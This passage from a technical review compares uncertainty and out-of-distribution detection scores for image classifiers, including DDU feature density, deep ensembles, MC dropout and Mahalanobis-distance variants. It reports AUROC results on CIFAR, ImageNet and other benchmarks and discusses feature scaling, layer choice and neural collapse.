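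The ensemble also misclassifies about 15% fewer CIFAR-10 images than the DDU network, because averaging five predictions cancels some of their individual errors. A density score cannot improve accuracy because it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, DDU had a larger advantage on SVHN. Its AUROC was 0.875, against 0.795 for the ensemble's predictive entropy, 0.770 for its mutual information and 0.774 for a single softmax. On Tiny-ImageNet, DDU scored 0.831 and the ensemble 0.830. The advantage on SVHN also depended on the network. It was 0.08 with the Wide ResNet, between 0.03 and 0.04 with two other ResNets, and 0.001 with a DenseNet, a design in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

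Mukhoti and colleagues also used the scores to separate CIFAR-10 images from blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted copies, and DDU again did better than the other single-pass methods. This experiment still tests detection rather than error ranking.

### ImageNet-O and the VGG result

In a larger test, the same researchers trained networks on ImageNet and used ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as the unfamiliar set. Its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of the known classes, which explains why softmax entropy does little better than guessing. The ensembles had three members.

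The published AUROCs differ considerably from those in the 2021 preprint by Mukhoti and colleagues, which other work may still quote.

| Network | Version | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2021 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| ResNet-50 | 2023 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.603 | 0.624 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 2021 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
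| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 2023 | 0.527 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.648 |
| VGG-16 | 2021 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.566 |
| VGG-16 | 2023 | 0.507 | 0.543 | 0.587 | 0.606 |

Both versions list the same classification accuracies, which suggests that the networks stayed the same and the detection test changed. Feature density and mutual information also rank in the same order in both. But DDU's AUROC with ResNet-50 rose by 0.12 between versions, more than its lead over the ensemble in either one, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

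With VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, the ensemble does better than feature density. The ensemble's mutual information performs almost as well as it does with ResNet-50, while feature density loses most of its advantage over guessing. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as evidence that the density score needs a network whose features respond to differences between inputs. The ensemble also did better with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but by a smaller margin, scoring 0.928 against 0.896 for feature density.

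The result fits the feature-collapse explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because VGG-16 differs from a ResNet in more than its lack of residual connections. It is stronger evidence that an engineer who has to use an existing network can't assume density will match an ensemble just because it did on a Wide ResNet.

The selection of images for ImageNet-O may also favour density scores. Choosing images that one ResNet-50 classifies confidently excludes many that softmax scores would detect. Other networks trained on the same data probably make some of the same confident mistakes, so the selection would put the ensemble at a disadvantage too. It should affect a density score less, because that score does not use the softmax.

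### MC dropout and Bayesian networks

DDU's main results for detecting unfamiliar images include neither MC dropout nor a Bayesian network, but an additional test with the Wide ResNet included SWAG. This approximate Bayesian method fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training and samples networks from it. Trained on CIFAR-10, SWAG scored 0.964 on SVHN, 0.903 on CIFAR-100 and 0.902 on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly below DDU each time.

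In 2022, Postels and colleagues compared DDU and several other single-pass methods with MC dropout and deep ensembles, using the same ResNet-50 design for all. They judged the single-pass methods competitive at detecting OOD images, but not at ranking errors.

The November 2026 benchmark in *probly* reports less favourable results for DDU. It trains ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tunes ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from publicly available weights. The OOD images are either "near" (similar to the training images) or "far". For CIFAR-10, the near set is CIFAR-100, and the far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, and NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that its makers checked one by one for ImageNet classes. The far sets show textures and wild plants and animals.

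Each method uses the measure of epistemic uncertainty from its original paper. DDU uses the feature density score, while the ensemble, MC dropout and the Bayesian network use mutual information. The Bayesian network has an independent Gaussian for each weight. The AUROCs are averages over three runs.

| Method | Network passes per image | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
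|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 1 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DDU | 1 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| MC dropout | 100 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayesian network | 100 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On CIFAR-10, the results agree with earlier ones. DDU matches the ensemble on near images, does slightly better on far ones, and is well ahead of MC dropout and the Bayesian network, which need 100 passes. On ImageNet, DDU still beats MC dropout and the Bayesian network on far images, but on near images it does much worse than every other method in the table. A single network without special treatment beats it on near images by almost 0.1.

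Near images may be hard to detect by density because training a classifier brings similar objects together in feature space. An unfamiliar breed of dog could fall inside the cluster of a known breed, or between two known breeds whose clusters nearly touch. In the second case, the density might be fairly high, but the softmax would split its probability between the two breeds, which would indicate uncertainty. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

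Another possible reason is the training procedure. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for 90 epochs, or passes through the training set, whereas *probly* fine-tunes existing weights for 20. Spectral normalisation may have less effect when it is applied only during fine-tuning. The density also depends on how each group made the class covariances invertible, since separate covariances for a ResNet-50 are singular on ImageNet. DDU's results on ImageNet also varied more between runs than those of the other methods in the table.

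The results also depend on the settings used for the competing methods. MC dropout used a dropout rate of 0.5, which is high for a ResNet, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse than the single network without dropout. The Bayesian network for ImageNet started with very narrow distributions centred on the public weights, so its samples may have stayed close to the original network. The ten ensemble members also started from those weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. Networks trained from separate random starts tend to differ more, so a standard deep ensemble may do better than the ImageNet figures suggest.

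Training a single model took about 3 hours on ImageNet and about 30 minutes on CIFAR-10. Training an ensemble took about 25 hours on ImageNet and about 5 hours on CIFAR-10. *probly* recommends ensembles to users who need good results on every task and calls DDU a sound alternative when efficiency matters. The CIFAR-10 results support that advice better than the ImageNet results do. Temperature scaling, which fits one number after training, takes even less computation than DDU and did better on both ImageNet tests.

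### The choice of ensemble score

Whether density matches an ensemble depends partly on which score is computed from the ensemble's predictions. In the first table, DDU does worse than predictive entropy on CIFAR-100 but ties with mutual information. On Tiny-ImageNet it does better than both, and mutual information does better than predictive entropy. Reporting only the better ensemble score for each test set gives the ensemble a small advantage, because nobody would know in advance which score to use.

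Predictive entropy cannot distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, but it often detects unfamiliar images anyway. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, so high predictive entropy usually comes from unfamiliarity.

The scoring rule has its largest effect in *probly*, which also applies a method called the credal wrapper to the same ten trained networks. For each class, the wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any network assigns. It then considers every probability distribution within those limits and measures epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among them.

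| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU feature density | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ten networks, mutual information | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Ten networks, credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

With the wrapper, which requires no further training, the ensemble beats DDU on all four tests. So DDU's lead on far CIFAR-10 images is due as much to the weakness of mutual information as to the strength of density.

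A poor choice of score can make detection worse. One alternative measures only disagreement about the top class, so it is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class, even if their probabilities differ widely. Using this measure with the same trained networks reduced the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.799 for the ensemble and from 0.838 to 0.608 for MC dropout. On this evidence, a claim that one method beats another at OOD detection means little unless it names the score.

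### Limits of comparing two datasets

Postels and colleagues point out that OOD detection is independent of the model, in the sense that a method can do well in these tests without measuring anything about the classifier's predictions. A separate program trained only to recognise the style of CIFAR-10 photographs could get a high AUROC on house numbers, but it would not show which photographs the classifier gets wrong.

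The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is not always clear. Some older test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's own classes, so a detector lost points for correctly treating them as familiar. Every image in NINCO was checked to avoid this. CIFAR-10 has classes for cars and large trucks but deliberately excludes pickups, which are a class in CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels a pickup "truck" has arguably given a useful answer, but the test requires a high uncertainty score for that image.

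The benchmarks also contain a far higher proportion of unfamiliar images than most systems would encounter. *probly* uses equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones can have an AUROC of about 0.98, as good as the best result on SVHN. But if only 1 image in 1,000 were unfamiliar, then among 100,000 images this detector would flag 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

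Standard image sets also contain few ambiguous images, so they hardly test whether a score separates ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. This limitation matters more for the comparison between density and softmax scores.

### Ambiguous digits

To test this, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, a dataset with equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous handwritten digits. The ordinary digits came from MNIST, a standard dataset. For the ambiguous ones, they used a generative network to blend pairs of digits into images that could reasonably be read as either digit, and gave each image several labels drawn from the predictions of an existing ensemble. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

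They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and measured how well each score separated digits from clothing.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early design | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy performed about equally in all three networks because they were all unsure about ambiguous digits, as they should be, and the entropies of those digits overlapped with those of the clothing. Feature density separated the digits from the clothing almost perfectly in the ResNet, but it did worse than softmax entropy in LeNet.

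Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but the density score did not, since their densities overlapped even in the ResNet. The experiment therefore supports DDU's use of two separate scores, although clothing is so unlike handwriting that the results give little evidence of how well DDU detects subtler kinds of unfamiliarity. The three networks also differ in many respects, so the improvement from LeNet to ResNet cannot be attributed to spectral normalisation alone.

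### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning is a more practical test of the same distinction. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits. In each round, they trained a ResNet-18 and then labelled the 5 digits with the highest uncertainty, until they had 300 labelled digits. The ensemble had three members.

| Score used to choose digits | Labels needed for 90% accuracy |
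|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 185 |
| DDU feature density | 160 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 155 |

DDU and mutual information differed by a single round of labelling. DDU needed a third of the ensemble's training time because it retrained only one network in each round. In a test on clean CIFAR-10 images, which started with 1,000 labels and added 500 at a time up to 20,000, DDU again beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

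It is somewhat surprising that density works with only 160 labels, an average of 16 per digit, because a ResNet-18 has 512 features. With so few examples, the class covariances are far from invertible, so the score must depend heavily on whatever adjustment makes them usable.

The benefit was larger when the unlabelled pool contained 60,000 ambiguous digits and only 1,000 ordinary ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. DDU and the ensemble's mutual information both did much better than SNGP, DUQ and the feature density of a VGG-16. DDU also beat the ensemble's predictive entropy, by a margin that grew with the number of labels.

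This pool suits mutual information particularly well. The researchers used an ensemble's mutual information to filter out junk images when they made the ambiguous digits. The remaining digits are therefore likely to have low mutual information, which makes them easy to pass over with that score. The filtering did not directly help feature density, so its result is more informative.

On less ambiguous data, *probly* found little benefit from using density to choose which examples to label. Its CIFAR-10 test began with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. The results below are accuracies averaged over the whole process. The letter data are numerical measurements of printed capitals, and the synthetic data have five classes.

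| Network and score used to choose examples | CIFAR-10 | Letters | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.875 |
| Single network, margin between the top two classes | 0.815 | 0.959 | 0.890 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.814 | 0.943 | 0.693 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 0.817 | 0.962 | 0.655 |
| Bayesian network, mutual information | 0.783 | 0.955 | 0.316 |
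| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.843 | 0.960 | 0.783 |

On CIFAR-10, density did about as well as the margin between the two most probable classes, which any classifier provides. DDU's softmax entropy, at 0.819, did slightly better than its density. The ensemble had the highest accuracy, mainly because it is a better classifier. Even with randomly chosen examples, it matched a single network that used the margin.

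On the synthetic data, every epistemic score in the table did worse than random choice. *probly* suggests that examples near the boundaries between classes are useful to label, and aleatoric uncertainty tends to be high there. Selecting by density favours isolated examples instead, which may reveal little about where the boundary lies. The two sets of experiments are compatible if ambiguous examples near a boundary are useful in small numbers but waste labels when they fill most of the pool.

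### Segmentation and running time

The published DDU paper compares density with MC dropout on one task, semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Mukhoti and colleagues used Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with labelled outlines of objects. They found that pixels of the same class had similar features even when far apart in the image, so they could fit one Gaussian per class to all pixels together instead of a separate mixture for each position.

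| Method | Overlap with the correct regions | Running time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax | 78.5% | 275 ms |
| DDU | 78.5% | 264 ms |
| Ensemble of three | 78.5% | 876 ms |
| MC dropout, five passes | 78.6% | 1,577 ms |

The small difference in running time between DDU and the single network is probably due to measurement, since DDU runs a network of the same size and then also computes the density. The ensemble took about three times as long and MC dropout about six times. None of the methods noticeably changed the quality of the segmentation.

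The researchers then classed pixels as certain or uncertain at a range of thresholds. They measured how often certain pixels were correct, how often incorrect pixels were uncertain, and how often certainty matched correctness across all pixels. DDU did best on all three measures. In one photograph the network misclassified a large patch, and only the density score marked the whole patch as uncertain, while softmax entropy was high only along its edges. These were ordinary photographs from the same source as the training data. On altered street scenes, Postels and colleagues found that DDU was worse at ranking errors than both MC dropout and an ensemble.

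## How the network, the layer and feature scaling change the result

An engineer who has to use an already trained network can still choose which layers' features to use, how to scale them and which Gaussians to fit. These choices can change the AUROC by far more than the small gaps between DDU and an ensemble on CIFAR-10.

Lee and colleagues measured what two additions contribute to their tied Mahalanobis score. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used each score to detect SVHN house numbers. The last column gives the share of house numbers detected at a cutoff that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN, an earlier method, applies a temperature to the softmax and perturbs the input.

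| Score | AUROC | House numbers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 32% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 87% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 0.939 | 55% |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 0.983 | 92% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers combined | 0.984 | 91% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 0.991 | 96% |

The plain score does better than the softmax but worse than ODIN. Either addition is enough to put it ahead.

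### Input perturbation and layer combination

Input perturbation changes every pixel value by a small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction lowers the distance to the nearest class mean:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d²(x))

The network then processes the altered image, and the image's new distance is the score. The alteration lowers the distance for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so it improves detection only if the distance falls more for familiar ones. It also requires another pass through the network.

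To combine layers, Lee and colleagues average each layer's outputs over all positions in the image, which leaves one vector per layer. They fit class means and a tied covariance to each layer separately, then take a weighted sum of the layers' scores. Earlier layers were often better than the last one at detecting Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN, a set of photographed scenes. This may be because earlier layers keep image details that later layers discard.

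Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset they then tested on. A deployed system rarely has such examples, so this procedure makes the method look better than it would be in practice. They therefore repeated the tuning, replacing the unfamiliar images with adversarial ones, which are familiar images altered slightly to fool the network. The table gives AUROCs for the ResNet.

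| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Softmax | Tuned on the unfamiliar dataset | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.758 | 0.982 | 0.823 |

The full method still beats the softmax in every row. But most of its improvement over the plain score's 0.939 disappears for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the drop is even larger with CIFAR-100.

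Tuning on the wrong unfamiliar dataset can make the method worse than guessing. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the full method for a CIFAR-100 ResNet on house numbers and then tested it on LSUN. The AUROC was 0.434, compared with 0.982 after tuning on LSUN itself. Tuning on Tiny-ImageNet and testing on house numbers worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.909. An engineer could not know beforehand which of these cases applied.

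Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, learned weights for the four main blocks of a ResNet. The early blocks got most of the weight for some microscope images of tissue, the middle blocks for endoscopic video and the late blocks for ImageNet. Even for a single ImageNet network, tuning on SSB-hard gave different weights from tuning on NINCO. The layer combination introduced by Lee and colleagues averaged 0.984 over three medical tasks but only 0.544 on ImageNet, where the last layer alone reached 0.898.

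Their own method, PRISM, combines the layers before fitting anything. It averages each layer's outputs over the image, scales each layer's vector to length one and joins the vectors end to end. It then keeps the 512 directions in which the training data vary most, computes a tied Mahalanobis distance within them, and multiplies the squared distance by the squared length of the part of the vector outside those directions. The method needs no unfamiliar examples and adds less than 1% to the running time for batches of 16 or more images.

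| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Three medical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.638 | 0.898 | 0.835 |
| Mahalanobis, layer weights tuned on unfamiliar data | 0.782 | 0.544 | 0.984 |
| PRISM | 0.866 | 0.900 | 0.949 |

Earlier layers add almost nothing to the last one on ImageNet but a lot on the medical tasks. Tuned weights also do better than PRISM there, so tuning is worthwhile for someone who has examples of the unfamiliar inputs they expect.

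### A score that ignores the classes

The Mahalanobis score is supposed to measure how well an input fits its nearest class. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether the classes matter by fitting a single Gaussian to all the training features and using the squared Mahalanobis distance from its mean, d²₀(z), as the score.

This class-free score separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.939, the same as the original. Both scores reached 0.991 with perturbation and several layers. Euclidean distance from the mean reached only 0.893, so using the covariance improved the result, but using the class labels did not.

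Their explanation is that most of the signal lies in low-variance directions that the classifier hardly uses. A high score therefore means that an image differs in general from the training images, but it is weak evidence that the classifier is unsure about the class.

If that is right, adding a score that does depend on the classification should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added one such score, ODIN, to the weighted combination, tuned everything on house numbers and tested on LSUN. The AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.984 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, whose detector was badly tuned, it rose only from 0.434 to 0.519.

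The explanation also suggests that the class-free score should fail on unfamiliar objects photographed in the same style as the training images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 can be used to test this because their classes differ but their images look alike. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the class-free score detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.529, close to guessing.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

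That figure comes from Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. The original score, with one mean per class, did better on the same task at 0.749 but still worse than the softmax at 0.801. Their remedy is to subtract the class-free distance:

u_R(z) = minₖ d²ₖ(z) − d²₀(z)

The result compares how well the nearest class explains the features with how well the training data as a whole explain them.

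A simulation shows why this helps. Ren and colleagues generated two classes with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The class means are −1 and 1 in one feature and zero in all the others. Unfamiliar points have a mean of −3 or 3 in that one feature and otherwise follow the same distribution as familiar ones. Their mean is 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so they are easy to recognise.

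The plain score still ranks many unfamiliar points wrongly. Every feature adds about 1 to a familiar point's squared distance, which averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. The unusual feature raises the average by only 64 for unfamiliar points, so the two sets of scores overlap heavily and the AUROC is 0.83.

In the other 1,023 features, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are the same, so these features cancel out of the relative score. The score then averages about 0 for familiar points and about 56 for unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC is 1.

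Real features behaved similarly in the CIFAR-100 network. CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther away than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions of greatest variance. In the remaining directions the average distances were about the same, so these directions mostly added noise. The next table gives AUROCs for detecting CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-100, and for the reverse task. The vision transformer (ViT), a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches, was pretrained on a larger dataset.

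| Network | Training data | Unfamiliar data | Softmax | Plain | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| ViT, before fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | not available | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| ViT, after fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.931 |

Fine-tuning the transformer on CIFAR-100 improved detection much more than the subtraction did, and after fine-tuning, the subtraction made detection slightly worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not distinguish between classes, which leaves little noise to cancel.

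House numbers stand out in directions of small variance, while CIFAR-10 images stand out to a CIFAR-100 network in directions of large variance. The relative score suits the second case better. In a direction where all the classes have the same mean, its two terms cancel no matter how far away the input is, so it can discard the signal that distinguishes a house number. Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar images. The relative score reduced the share of NINCO images that passed as familiar from 70% to 58%, but it raised the average share over five unfamiliar sets, including textures and wild plants and animals, from 50% to 63%.

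Changing the covariance can also improve detection of similar images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) does this with a ResNet-18 and raises the average AUROC on such images from 0.688 to 0.798. The adjustment improves the relative score too.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

Pre-trained networks with similar accuracy can give very different results. Müller and Hein compared SwinV2, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, with a ViT at 84.5%. With the plain Mahalanobis score, 58% of NINCO images were wrongly classed as familiar in SwinV2, but only 31% in the ViT. They traced the difference to SwinV2's widely varying feature lengths.

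Suppose one class has a mean of length 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a second, equally common class has a mean of length 40 and a standard deviation of 4. The tied covariance averages the variances, 1 and 16, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9. A vector 4 units from the first class's mean is a clear outlier, at 4 of that class's standard deviations, while a vector 4 units from the second class's mean is only 1 standard deviation away, which is ordinary. Under the tied covariance, both are 1.4 standard deviations away and get the same score.

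In SwinV2, long feature vectors got high scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was familiar, so unfamiliar images with short vectors passed as familiar. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images and got worse when they shortened them. Length also explains some failures on plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network only weakly.

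Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length,

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

and computes the class means, the covariance and the test scores from the scaled vectors. In the example, both classes then have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The outlier of the short class is nearly 4 standard deviations from its mean, and the ordinary member of the long class is about 1 away.

Müller and Hein tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones, averaged over five datasets. Lower is better. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from the scaled feature vector to those of the closest training examples instead of a fitted Gaussian.

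| Network | Softmax | Highest logit | Nearest neighbours | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 35.0 | 28.5 | 30.8 | 27.8 | 25.8 | 18.8 |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 46.5 | 34.6 | 54.3 | 25.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 44.5 |
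| Average of all 44 networks | 52.7 | 49.0 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 34.9 |

Scaling improved the plain score in 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the methods tested in 30 of them. In 17 tests on simple synthetic images, the plain score failed 5 with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT trained on images and captions, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

Two of the three exceptions are ViTs trained with "augreg", a chosen mix of image alterations and regularisation. Their feature lengths already behave roughly as the Gaussian model predicts, so scaling has little to correct. The third is the standard ResNet-50, where feature length may carry useful information that scaling discards, although scaling did help on NINCO.

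The networks in the two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture but nearly opposite results. Contrastive training, which directly pulls together the features of images from the same class, made the plain Mahalanobis score almost useless and improved the highest logit considerably. A result for "ResNet-50" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the network was trained.

### Neural collapse

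Classifiers often continue training after they have learned to classify every training image correctly. Their features then tend towards a particular arrangement called neural collapse. *MahaVar* lists its four parts:

- The features of each class contract around the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the overall mean.
- The final layer's weights for each class align with that class's mean.
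- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The means of ten classes, measured from their overall mean, span at most nine directions. Collapse reduces the training features' variation in the other directions, so a deviation there increases the Mahalanobis distance more. This helps detect unfamiliar inputs if they still vary in those directions, but not if they fall inside a cluster. Complete collapse would leave a covariance of zero, which has no inverse.

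Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) point out in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the contraction is also often weaker on test data than on training data. New inputs from known classes can then look too far from their class means. This could explain a result from Ren and colleagues, who trained a network to recognise bacteria from DNA sequences. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the plain Mahalanobis score's AUROC for detecting unknown bacteria fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off, ending at 0.690. They did not measure collapse, so the link is a guess, but the detector is still worth checking separately from the classifier when choosing how long to train.

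*MahaVar* uses the collapsed arrangement to get more out of the distances. A familiar input should be close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, so its distances to the class means should vary a lot. With C classes whose means are a distance L apart, an input exactly at one mean has one squared distance of 0 and C − 1 squared distances of L². Their variance is

(C − 1) L⁴ / C²

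For ten classes and L² = 100, this is 900. An unfamiliar input equally far from every class has a variance of zero. The new score computes the squared Mahalanobis distances from length-scaled features and subtracts a multiple of their variance from the smallest one:

u(z) = minₖ d²ₖ(ẑ) − α · Varₖ[ d²ₖ(ẑ) ]

Averaged over three ImageNet networks, the AUROC rose from 0.878 with Mahalanobis++ to 0.886 when the variance was added. The variance alone was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.599. Adding it to the plain score, without length scaling, raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.868, so scaling and variance partly correct the same problem.

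The gain also depended on whether the features had at least the C − 1 dimensions that the collapsed arrangement needs. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the AUROC rose by 0.012 in a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, which have more than 1,000 features, but by only 0.003 in a ViT with 768. α was chosen using a validation set of unfamiliar images, so the earlier objection to tuning applies here too. It is weaker here because α is the only number to tune, and a version without it did about as well on the ResNet-50.

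### When nearest-neighbour and logit scores do better

A nearest-neighbour score does not assume a shape for each class, so it can handle clusters that no Gaussian fits. However, it requires storing the training features, which take about 10 GB for ImageNet with 2,048 features per image, compared with 17 MB for a tied covariance. Logit scores need only the network's outputs. The simplest is the highest logit, and the energy score is the log of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

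The *MahaVar* experiments compare these types of score on the same networks. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 0.787 | 0.808 |
| Highest logit | 0.900 | 0.803 | 0.781 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.834 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 0.881 | 0.669 | 0.802 |
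| Mahalanobis++ | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.878 |
| Mahalanobis++ with variance | 0.911 | 0.838 | 0.886 |

Without feature scaling, the Gaussian score does worse than the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its CIFAR-100 result is far below the 0.98 that Lee and colleagues reported after tuning on each unfamiliar dataset, although the networks and test sets also differ. With scaling, the Gaussian score does best on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but nearest neighbours still do slightly better on CIFAR-10.

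Two methods that adjust the features before computing the logits did best on the ResNet-50 but failed on the other architectures. One of them, ASH-S, had an AUROC of 0.232 on the Swin transformer, which means it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than images like those in the training data. Scaled Gaussian scores rarely fail that badly, which is a good reason to prefer them when the detector can't be tested on the network it will be used with.

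Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report a less favourable result for small datasets. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned ViTs, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny-ImageNet. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the training data, measured in a separate network's features. For each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

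| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on familiar images | Softmax scores | Softmax scores |
| Near | Energy and highest logit | No single type |
| Middle and far | Closeness to class means, distance to the decision boundary, a nearest-neighbour and energy hybrid | Mostly the part of the feature vector outside the main training directions |

Mahalanobis++ beat the plain score in 93% of the VGG comparisons and 61% of the ViT comparisons, but neither was often among the leading scores. One exception was the plain score on far datasets, when the VGG network was trained with a loss that lets it abstain. On ImageNet, however, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the plain score was best in 6%.

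Unlike the ViTs, the VGG networks were close to neural collapse, which may explain why different scores performed best for the two types of network. When the final layer's weights line up with the class means, the logits already measure closeness to those means, so a Gaussian adds less information. In the ViTs, much of the signal was outside the main directions, as it was for house numbers in the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

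Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to choose a score without using any unfamiliar data. They trained a simple model to predict which scores would work well, based on eight measurements of how far a network had collapsed. After training on VGG-13 networks, it recommended about 8 of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18 network. The gap between the best recommended score and the true best was 55% to 80% smaller than with any single score used for every network. On 47 ImageNet networks and the fine-tuned ViTs, the recommendations did about as well as a random list of the same length. For those networks, an engineer still has to test the candidate scores on unfamiliar images similar to those expected in use.

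## Predicting errors under gradual change

Gradually degrading familiar images tests whether an uncertainty score tracks the classifier's mistakes, which a score doesn't need to do to detect OOD inputs. A network may recognise a photograph of a dog until it becomes too blurry, and a useful score should be higher on the versions the network gets wrong. Postels and colleagues tested several single-pass methods this way in 2022, and feature density did badly.

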